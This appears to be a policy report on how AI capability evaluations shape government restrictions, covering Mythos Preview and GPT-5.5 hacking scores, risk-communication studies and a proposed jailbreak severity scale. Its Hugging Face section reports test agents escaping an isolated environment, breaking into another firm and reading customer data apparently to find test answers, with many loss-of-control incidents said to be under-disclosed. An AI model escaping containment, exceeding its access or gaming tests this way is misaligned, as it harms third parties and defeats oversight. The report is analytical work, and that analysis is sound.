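### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the pair of models that came out 16 days apart in April 2026. They scored similarly on AISI's first tests but were received very differently in Washington.

A fair comparison requires everything else about the two models to be alike, and a good deal was not.

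| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released or announced | 7 April | 23 April |
| On AISI's 32-step network | First to finish | Second to finish |
| Developer's description | A "striking leap" | "High", like its two predecessors |
| Access | About 50 organizations | General sale |
| Main protection against misuse | Choice of partners and contract terms | Filters; fewer for vetted defenders |
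| Attacks on well-defended software | Anthropic reports working ones | OpenAI reports no critical-severity ones |
| Developer and Pentagon | In court | No known dispute |

The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the decision not to sell the model to its "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic states in a footnote on page 13 that its scaling policy did not require this decision, and concludes on the next page that "catastrophic risks remain low". Someone who read only the abstract would have been much more alarmed than someone who read further.

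OpenAI's card presents GPT-5.5 as another model at a level the company had already reached, but it includes results that another company might have emphasized. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.5 on long attack scenarios and found an average success rate of 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. Each success cost 2.7 times less. Irregular also judged that the model gave significant help to novice and moderately skilled attackers.

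This is some evidence that framing matters, since gains of this kind produced panic in one case and not in the other. The best argument against that reading is in the same document. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. The model found promising leads but never turned them into a working attack of critical severity. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself.

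If both accounts are right, the two models differed in the skill that matters most, AISI's tests missed the difference, and officials had good reason to treat the models differently. The two companies used different software, amounts of computing and standards of success, so their results are hard to compare. But the results do mean that similar AISI scores can't be taken as proof of similar danger.

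CAISI's findings also help explain the lack of alarm over GPT-5.5. In CAISI's pre-release tests, the model did better on benchmarks than earlier GPT models, but CAISI's experts saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed it by hand. Officials who read that and took no action on GPT-5.5 were following a government assessment. But the assessment compared GPT-5.5 with an older OpenAI model, when the urgent question that month was how it compared with Mythos Preview.

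The order of release probably also mattered. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in March, it would have been the first model to finish AISI's network, and it might have drawn the stronger response. One pair of models isn't enough to separate the effect of coming first from the effect of Anthropic's announcement.

OpenAI was also open with the government about its work. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that on 21 April the company demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, its model for security work, to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington. Most of them handled day-to-day security, so they could appreciate what they saw but had no power to restrict it. Anthropic's warning, by contrast, had reached the Treasury secretary and the vice president. To prompt restrictions, a demonstration seems to need an audience with the power to act as well as a striking result.

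The White House later objected, for separate reasons, to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, on top of the roughly 50 that already had it. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two grounds. One was misuse, a worry that had grown because a group of unauthorized users in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The other was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own use.

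Anthropic disputed the second ground. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the White House did believe compute was limited, then part of this restriction was meant to keep a valuable tool available to the government and had little to do with danger. That motive would still imply that officials thought the model exceptional. Even so, the result was odd, because the White House objected to 70 more vetted companies using Mythos Preview in a week when any paying customer could use GPT-5.5.

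The contrast had widened by June. While Anthropic was under an order about foreign nationals, OpenAI announced more partnerships for its security work in Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries, as Axios reported. Distrust of Anthropic in particular, or a belief that Mythos 5 was far more capable than other models, would better explain this contrast than a general fear of foreign access to powerful hacking models.

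Britain reacted to the same measurements in yet another way. AISI, which had tested both models in depth, discussed them together. It passes its findings to bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on protecting themselves. Britain is not known to have restricted either model. This may be because it found the measurements less alarming, but it also had less opportunity to restrict the models, since both developers are American.

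### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models gave an unplanned demonstration of their capabilities. During a hacking evaluation, AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), summarizing the state's complaint, reports that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently in search of the answers to the test.

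OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, sent a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

California's suit against OpenAI is mainly about how the company behaved, rather than the frightening ability its agents displayed. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes claims under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to stop its agents and deceived the public about it. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. A developer with a much weaker model could face the same suit if it had made the same promises and hidden the same failures.

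Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. But this finding is an argument for better supervision. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and its reported demands don't include withdrawing a particular model.

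The fines would be small if a court counted each of the 80 incidents once. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so the total would be $400,000. But a court could instead count, for example, the number of customers OpenAI misled, and the total could then be very large. Either way, the court orders matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

OpenAI complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June. If OpenAI is right, California chose its target because of an incident, not a measured difference between companies. That would resemble the pattern the hypothesis describes, except that the trigger was an incident rather than perceived capability. But law enforcement normally starts with an event that harmed someone, so it is unsurprising that investigators would look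 first at the company whose product broke into another firm.

The speed of a response is also a poor measure of alarm. Officials restricted Fable 5 about a day after hearing of a bypass with no known victims, while a lawsuit over a real break-in, surely the more serious event, came 118 days after the disclosure. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to act, but a state needs evidence that will stand up in court. The state that sued also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

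### The October task force and the autumn's proofs

President Trump announced a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) connects the announcement to a White House meeting with AI executives the week before, at which, according to Trump, the companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. It mentions no new model, test result or incident as the trigger, although OpenAI had disclosed the break-in 75 days before the announcement.

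The task force isn't a restriction either. Its declared purpose is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead and protect Americans' interests. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who could restrict companies through their own agencies, but creating the task force didn't block anything. The break-in may have helped bring about the accord, and so indirectly the task force, though there is no public evidence of that.

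In October and November 2026, AI systems proved a series of famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Few events could do more to persuade people that models have a new kind of ability, yet no government is known to have restricted a model because of these proofs. The task force can't have been a response to the Riemann proof, which came out seven weeks later.

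An informal request could have gone unreported. But if no restriction followed, the hypothesis needs amending: a perceived capability jump would not be enough by itself, and people would also have to dread what the model might do. A proof threatens nobody directly. It also makes people feel good about the technology, which, if the affect heuristic is right, should make them judge its risks as lower. An official could decide against a restriction without any heuristic, by reasoning that a proof mostly doesn't help an attacker.

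### How far the comparison goes

Twelve episodes can't show what causes restrictions, and these twelve are especially hard to compare because they involve several governments, different laws and very different kinds of danger. The sample also includes only episodes that somebody wrote about.

That last problem can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose officials restrict 10 of 100 models that alarm the public and 10 of 100 that don't, so that alarm makes no difference. Restrictions on famous models are usually more likely to make the news than a quiet request to an obscure developer. If reporters find out about nine of the restrictions in the first group and two in the second, alarm will seem to make a restriction more than four times as likely.

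The count of days has a similar weakness because it depends on the starting point. Italy's order came 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, 16 days after GPT-4 and 10 days after the data leak. Someone could make regulators seem quick to act after a vivid event by counting from the leak, or slow by counting from the launch. Only a starting point fixed in advance would prevent this.

Of the claim's three parts, the one about attention has the most support. Dolly, R1 and Mythos Preview all caught the attention of people who could impose restrictions, while several models that had reached a company's own warning level apparently did not. The mathematical proofs suggest that a capability has to frighten people as well as impress them to have this effect. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because attention that leads to nothing rarely gets reported. For example, Bessent may have asked pointed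 questions about GPT-5.3-Codex in February without anyone outside the Treasury hearing of it.

The claim about timing fits Dolly and Fable 5 reasonably well, since officials acted before an assessment was finished or without publishing one, but it fits poorly where the law requires a slow procedure.

The claim that perceived jumps drive restrictions has the least support when it comes to severity. In almost every episode, the authority used whatever power it already had. Clinton controlled federal funding and cut it off. A privacy regulator stopped the use of data, the Commerce Department required an export license, and a state attorney general went to court. It would be hard to guess from these measures either how frightened anyone was or what the models had scored.

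CAISI's files contain a much better sample. If it published a list of its evaluations with the date of each result and the date a senior official first saw it, researchers could check whether high scores or public alarm came first. They could also include cases in which nothing happened.

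## Reporting formats that give numbers weight

An official can receive a score weeks before a decision and still not use it. Researchers have tested several ways of presenting numbers so that people give them more weight. Most of these tests were in medicine, public statistics and government spending.

A format can also change decisions without improving anyone's understanding. Suppose officials who see plain scores would restrict 40% of dangerous models and 20% of ordinary ones. A new format that raises those figures to 60% and 40% has made officials more alarmed but no better at distinguishing the two kinds of model. A format that changes the figures to 65% and 15% has helped them tell the models apart.

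### Comparisons and calculators

*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested two formats on 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies. Their jobs involved producing or interpreting evidence, or deciding which programs to fund. Each employee read descriptions of six hypothetical programs and stated the most they would spend on each one from their department's budget. The programs varied at random in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an intermediate one.

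Toma and Bell combined these features into one measure of impact and estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in what participants would spend for each 1% change in impact. An elasticity of 1 would mean participants valued programs in proportion to impact. Their estimate was 0.33 (90% confidence interval: 0.21 to 0.45). If it held over a wide range, participants would spend only about 2.1 times as much (10^0.33) on a program with ten times the impact.

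Showing two similar programs on one screen raised the elasticity by 0.26, to 0.59. At that elasticity, participants would spend about 3.9 times as much on a program with ten times the impact. An "impact calculator", which converted a program's total cost into a yearly cost per person affected, raised the elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53, although participants could have worked out the yearly cost from information they already had. Both formats therefore improved understanding, in that participants' judgments followed the differences between programs more closely.

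The experiment also sampled 500 members of the public, whose elasticity was lower, at 0.21. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that the comparison added 0.25 and the calculator 0.17. Using both roughly doubled the effect.

These findings call for caution. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, only 13% of the 1,469 employees invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in evidence. The money was also hypothetical. Officials can have good reasons not to value programs in strict proportion to impact, but those reasons don't explain why changing the format changed their answers so much.

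A comparison is easy to provide for AI models, because testers usually run several models on the same test. A calculator is harder, because someone has to choose the unit. One candidate is the average cost of a completed attack:

cost per completed attack = cost of one attempt / success rate

GPT-5.5's tokens cost between a fifth and a quarter as much as Mythos Preview's. On AISI's 32-step network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, a completed attack costs 40% to 50% as much with GPT-5.5 as with Mythos Preview. An official would probably worry more about GPT-5.5 after seeing the cost per completed attack, and more about Mythos Preview after seeing the success rates.

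Cost matters a great deal to a criminal gang but much less to a foreign intelligence service, so neither figure suits every purpose. Chang et al. (2024) warn in *Does counting change what counts?* that people may not think about what a number leaves out. A single figure would make this worse if officials treated it as a complete measure of danger.

### Frequencies and frightening images

Clinicians deciding whether to discharge a psychiatric patient have a problem much like that of an official deciding whether to restrict an AI model, because either mistake can do serious harm. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied how wording affects such judgments among forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*. As part of this research, they mailed a survey to the 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, and 409 replied.

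*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, describes an experiment in which clinicians read another expert's estimate of how likely a patient was to become violent. When the estimate was a "20% chance", 21% refused to discharge the patient. When it was 20 out of every 100 similar patients, 41% refused. The percentage made clinicians picture one person who would probably hurt nobody, while the frequency made them picture violent patients.

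The information was the same, so the extra refusals came from alarm rather than a better understanding of the risk. The 41% refusal rate may still have been right, since the clinicians who saw percentages may have been too relaxed. But if changing the format can nearly double refusals at the same level of risk, whoever writes the report has a lot of power over the decision.

*Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 psychologists, found that frequencies and vivid descriptions of violence both made clinicians more cautious only if they worked in forensic facilities. Experience therefore may not protect people from this effect. Security officials who deal with attacks every day may likewise picture an attack more readily.

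Frequencies do make clear which group a number describes, though a percentage can often do the same. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, advises against statements like "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they don't specify 10% of whom. It recommends naming the group and the period, as in 10 of every 100 people with pre-diabetes each year, but accepts "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes" as equally good. Testers of an AI model could similarly write "30% of attempts on a small, undefended network" and avoid the more frightening picture of 30 networks out of 100.

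Wording does not always matter as much as it did for the clinicians. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) drew on surveys of 5,520 people in Britain and found that format generally had small effects. It recommends using mainly percentages, and adding a frequency out of 10,000 for balance because it makes the risk seem higher. It also found that comparisons with other risks people face were less helpful than examples of people at higher and lower risk from the same disease. For officials, this suggests comparing a model's hacking ability with that of other models and leaving out comparisons with plane crashes or pandemics.

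### Labels

Testers can also add words such as "poor" or "excellent" to a number. In *Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009), Ellen Peters and colleagues ran four experiments in which adults judged the quality of health care. Participants made more use of the scores when graphs had labels and lines dividing the scores into categories than when they didn't. The labels and lines also reduced the influence of an irrelevant mood among people who were less comfortable with numbers.

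This is encouraging, because an official's opinion of a company could influence their judgment of its model in much the same way. But the moods in the experiments were unrelated to the decision. Fear of a cyberattack is partly a reaction to the danger itself, so a label may weaken it less.

Labels don't always work. In *“R” you getting this?*, Vromans, Bol and colleagues (2024) tested 1,168 Dutch adults on the reproduction number for COVID-19, the average number of people one infected person infects, which was then 1.38. Some participants saw it on a line that was green below 1, orange up to 1.1 and red above that. The colored line didn't affect how well people understood the number or how they evaluated it. One reason may be that the test of understanding asked how many people 100 carriers would infect, which a color can't help anyone calculate. People may also have known by October 2020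 that any figure above 1 was bad. If so, a label should help more with an unfamiliar hacking score.

A label also becomes less informative as more models receive it. OpenAI treated three successive models as "High" in cybersecurity, so an official couldn't tell from the label alone whether the third was more dangerous than the first.

### Ranges and vague warnings

Testers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make officials distrust them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) examined this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

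Across the four experiments, adding a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. A range made almost no difference to trust in the people who produced the number. The researchers then tested 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article about unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" recognized that the number was less certain but did not trust it less. The word "estimated" by itself had no clear effect.

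*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. It used a less certain and more frightening statistic, that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. Giving the range slightly reduced trust in the figure but did not affect trust in its source. A vague warning about uncertainty reduced trust in both.

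So testers lose little credibility by publishing a range. But people may notice that a number is uncertain without understanding how uncertain it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the size of the range, participants' sense of the uncertainty didn't clearly change. This fits Vivalt and Coville's finding that policy staff neglected wide intervals. An official who reads "30% (11% to 60%)" also needs a sentence saying what the range means in practice, for example that the test can't show which of two models is stronger.

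### What reporting standards require

The main standard for reporting dangerous capabilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers only chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It is a checklist for model reports, the documents developers publish about the testing of new models. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The right-hand column below gives examples of what an official might still not know after reading a report that met the standard.

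| Part of the STREAM checklist | What a report should include | What an official might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, and any result that would rule it in or out | Who would act on that result |
| Test construction and grading | Number of questions, scoring method, quality checks | How much a higher score would help a real attacker |
| Drawing out the model's ability | Exact version, active safeguards, testing methods | Whether the public will get the same version |
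| Model performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs | Whether the score is unusual |
| Baseline performance | Human scores, or another comparison with an explanation | Whether older or rival models do as well |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, what would disprove it, near-term predictions, notable disagreements | Whether a restriction would reduce the danger |

For the decisions of 2026, the most important gap in the baseline requirement is that a developer can meet it by comparing a model only with human experts, not with other models. An official might then learn that the model beats most biologists without learning that models already on sale do too.

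STREAM is still useful to officials in other ways. A developer that states in advance what would disprove its conclusion can't easily explain away a bad result. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving any details that could help an attacker to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. They say that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting. A developer could therefore score well by describing a poor test perfectly.

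AISI's April post on Mythos Preview was about hacking, so STREAM didn't apply, but the post would have met several of its requirements. AISI gave the number of attempts, described the test conditions, compared the model with others, plotted the range between the best and worst attempts, and drew a conclusion no broader than its evidence. But it didn't give a confidence interval for the three successes in ten, or say what result would have ruled the danger out.

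American guidance is broader but also more technical. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff, though NIST also asked procurement specialists and business decision-makers for comments. A companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), shows how to estimate the uncertainty in a score more accurately and how to measure the difficulty of each question. These methods would help a tester decide whether two models really differ, but someone would still have to explain the answer to an official.

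In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* proposed a four-stage method for designing tests around an organization's own goals. This could make tests more relevant, because a Treasury official could start with a question about banks and then look for a suitable test. But it is a general method, not a format for reporting dangerous capabilities to senior officials.

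A July guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes attempts to break safeguards and tests of models working as agents, although it notes that much of its advice applies to agents too. This scope makes sense for a technical guide, but it leaves out much of what mattered in 2026. Mythos Preview alarmed officials by carrying out long tasks as an agent, and the June order followed a jailbreak.

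### Human task time as a unit

Time horizons solve part of the problem. They work somewhat like Toma and Bell's calculator, turning hundreds of test results into a unit everyone knows, such as hours. AISI also considers the time humans take to complete a task a more objective measure of its difficulty than the alternatives.

Time horizons can seem more exact than they are. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks behind its hacking time horizons and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

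A time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate that testers choose. In a common type of curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are

odds of success = (h / t)ᵇ

where h is the 50% time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 1. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is 1 hour. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which gives about 13 minutes. The same model could therefore appear in a briefing as a "four-hour", "one-hour" or "13-minute" model. It would also still complete a 16-hour task one time in five, so an official would be wrong to read four hours as an upper limit.

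The most serious mistake in reading a time horizon is to treat it as a measure of general ability. "It can do four hours of work" suggests that a model could replace an employee for half a day, but AISI's tasks are hacking exercises in self-contained setups. AISI also warns that models struggle with some things people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. Nor does a time horizon measure harm, since a flaw in a hospital's software that takes ten minutes to exploit could be enough to shut the hospital down, and solving a four-hour puzzle may be useless to a criminal.

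A safer wording would be "it solves four in five of the hacking exercises that take an expert an hour". Testers can then describe the trend in the same terms. If time horizons double every 4.7 months and today's model can handle one-hour exercises, the model from a year ago could handle ten-minute ones.

### The Mythos Preview result on half a page

The note below presents AISI's network result for an official with no technical training. It uses AISI's published findings as of mid-May 2026, by which time AISI had tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The ranges are 95% intervals, rounded to whole attempts.

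#### Can Mythos Preview take over a company's network? (15 May 2026)

The newest version can sometimes take over a network that is small and weakly defended if the attacker is already inside it. It took over AISI's simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, a task that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Full takeovers | Plausible result per 10 attempts in a much longer test |
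|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 to 8 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 |
| Opus 4.6, released in February | 0 of 10 | 0 to 3 |

This test alone isn't enough to conclude that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5, although the newer version completed a second simulated network that GPT-5.5 did not. GPT-5.5 is sold to the public with filters meant to block attacks, while only selected organizations can use Mythos Preview.

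In AISI's test, nobody defended the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so many real networks would be harder to attack. AISI also limited the computing used in each attempt, and an attacker who used more might do better.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are ahead of the trend AISI estimated in February. AISI can't measure exactly how far ahead they are because its tests are too easy. It also doesn't know whether progress has sped up for good.

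AISI has not shown that either model can break into a well-defended bank or power company. Its test also doesn't measure how well each developer prevents misuse, or how much restricting one model would reduce attacks while others remain available.

### Why the note leaves some numbers out

The note omits the 73% success rate on hacking puzzles because the official's question is about taking over networks, and success on separate puzzles is only indirect evidence of that ability. It also omits the average number of steps, which an official couldn't interpret without knowing how hard each step was. That average can go in an appendix for a technical adviser.

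Writing "6 of 10" instead of "60%" reminds the reader how small the test was. The frequency format may make the danger more vivid, as it did for the clinicians, but it is also an exact description of what happened in the test, and the reader can compare it with the row for GPT-5.5.

The date is essential because the comparison changed so fast. In mid-April, the note could have included Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.5, which OpenAI hadn't released. An official would have seen three takeovers by Mythos Preview and none by Opus 4.6, and might reasonably have concluded that no other model came close to Mythos Preview. AISI should have warned in the note that other companies' next models might soon catch up, and should have replaced the note within weeks.

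A later version should also mention that Epoch AI and *How good is Mythos?* give widely different estimates of how far ahead of trend the model was. An official who sees only one will be far too confident.

### Testing the formats on officials

None of these experiments tested officials deciding about AI models, and no known study has. Toma and Bell came closest, but their participants assessed the value of government programs, faced no emergency, and had nobody to blame them for a mistake.

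Their results may not carry over fully. Side-by-side comparisons and calculators seem to work by making a hard judgment easier. They may help much less if an official understands the probability but is too frightened to care about it, like the students in the electric shock experiment. The half-page note might then work well for routine decisions but fail in the emergencies where it matters most.

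Researchers could test the half-page note by giving some officials the note and others the original AISI post, and varying whether the model described was far ahead of others or about level with them. Half of each group could first read about a dramatic jailbreak. If the note works, officials who read it should restrict the stronger model more often, and the ordinary one less often, than officials who read the post, whether or not they first read about the jailbreak.

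With the figures used earlier, officials shown the original format would restrict the stronger model 40% of the time and the ordinary one 20% of the time. With the note, those rates would be 65% and 15%, so the gap between the models would grow from 20 to 50 percentage points. Detecting that change with 80% probability would take roughly 260 officials if each judged one model, and about twice as many to test it separately with and without the jailbreak. Fewer would be enough if each judged several models, as participants did with Toma and Bell's six programs.

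## Severity scales and responses fixed in advance

An official who understands a test result still has to decide what to do about it. A government can make part of that decision beforehand by adopting a severity scale, a shared set of a few ordered levels for rating how serious technical findings are, and attaching a duty to each level. In an emergency, officials would then argue mostly about which level a model had reached, and evidence can help settle that.

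### Asteroids, reactors and terror alerts

Astronomers rate asteroids that might hit Earth on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the energy of the impact. Level 3, for example, requires at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. In 2005 astronomers rewrote the scale's descriptions, which dated from 1999, because they had made asteroids sound alarming that nearly always turned out to be harmless. They changed the wording for levels 2 to 4 from events "meriting concern" to events "meriting attention by astronomers", but kept the calculation the same.

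The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on 27 January 2025, with a chance of just over 1% of hitting Earth in December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had already agreed to send a formal notice about any asteroid larger than 10 meters whose chance of impact passed 1%. It sent the notice two days later. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February and then fell sharply, and by 24 February the rating was 0.

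Astronomers had expected the number might rise before it fell. Suppose an asteroid's possible paths cover a strip of space, Earth takes up 1.5% of the strip, and new measurements rule out half of it. If Earth lies in the half that remains, the chance of a collision doubles to 3%; otherwise it drops to zero. People who know this in advance are less likely to think the danger is growing when the number rises.

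AI testers have a much harder job than asteroid trackers. Orbits follow well-understood physics, and several centers calculate the odds of impact independently. In this case, there were also almost eight years left to act, and nobody had a commercial interest in the asteroid.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. An event can be rated for harm to people or the environment, for a release of radiation inside a plant, or for the failure of safety systems even if no radiation escapes. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radiation but was rated level 3 because it disabled several safety systems.

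National authorities rate their own accidents, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, raised it to 5 within a week, and raised it to 7, the maximum, a month after the accident began. The evacuation didn't depend on the rating, and by the second day Japan had told everyone within 20 kilometers to leave. The scale is meant for telling the public how serious an event is, and emergency planners rely on other measurements.

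The US government's colored terror alerts, introduced in March 2002 with five levels from green to red, failed. Officials were supposed to consider factors such as how credible and specific a threat was, but the public seldom learned why the color had changed or what to do differently. In nine years the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that colleagues had pressed for a higher level shortly before the 2004 election. Those colleagues denied any political motive, and the level didn't change. In 2011 the government switched to alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a stated date.

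The asteroid scale used a measured input and made it easy to lower a rating back to 0, while the terror alert did neither. A scale for AI models could resemble either one.

### A scale for jailbreaks

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June 2026, it said that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were most urgent, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. After the models returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

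| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, and misuse would be severe |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Attackers need skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

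Adding the scores gives a level from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), with each level several times more serious than the one below it.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by the same factor, k. The danger is then proportional to

k^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

On that assumption, a jailbreak scoring 4, 1, 1 and 1 is as serious as one scoring 1, 2, 2 and 2. The first gives experts a powerful new capability that is hard to obtain and reproduce, while the second gives modest help to many more people. Anthropic offers no data to show that these are equally bad, which is far from obvious.

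Two rules take precedence over the arithmetic. If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find. People can also set the final level above the calculated one, but never below it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, would take a long time to fix, or is worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

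Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is the right way to decide whether restricting one model would help, but it can hide a growing danger. If a company sells a powerful hacking model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models add less to what attackers can already do, so those jailbreaks score lower even though the world has become more dangerous. Officials would need to track the total danger separately.

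The draft also says little about what should follow from each level. Anthropic promised to start deploying fixes immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but no level commits a government to anything. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws on the systems that security teams use for software flaws. The best known, CVSS, gives each flaw a severity score out of 10. A later one, SSVC, uses a few questions to reach a recommended action, such as fixing the flaw at once or just monitoring it. An official deciding what to do about a model needs something closer to SSVC.

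### Scoring the Amazon report

Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a score for the bypass that led to the June order, but their public positions suggest roughly how each would have scored it.

| Criterion | Anthropic's likely view | Officials' likely view |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero or very low, since weaker models found the same flaws | High, if the bypass leads to Mythos 5's abilities |
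| Breadth | Low, since it reached only routine defensive work | Possibly high, since the same trick might unlock other requests |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, since it yielded only one exploit | High, since rewording the request was enough |
| Discoverability | Low, since Amazon reported it privately | High, since Amazon found it within days of launch |

The result depends on the disagreement over capability gain. In Anthropic's view, the score may well be zero, in which case the other three rows don't count. Officials would have had to show that the bypass got Fable 5 to do something that GPT-5.5 and other available models couldn't. The government's own testers could have run that baseline comparison.

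But officials were worried about what the next jailbreak might reach, and the draft scores only what this one did. The nuclear scale accounts for that kind of risk, as the Vandellòs fire shows. A jailbreak scale could do the same by giving some points for the failure of an important safeguard, capped so that such a failure alone could never justify the most severe response.

Officials might also have tried to raise the level at their discretion. The draft doesn't make clear whether anyone can do that once a jailbreak has scored zero. The listed reason closest to their concern is that a fix would take a long time, but Anthropic had a new filter within about two weeks.

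Anthropic wrote the scale after its dispute with the government, and the most important criterion is the one on which Anthropic had the best evidence. The criterion is still sound, but Anthropic's interest in the result is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Some laws already set numerical thresholds, mostly for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can ultimately order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as President Biden's 2023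 executive order did. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. It would fall just inside the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

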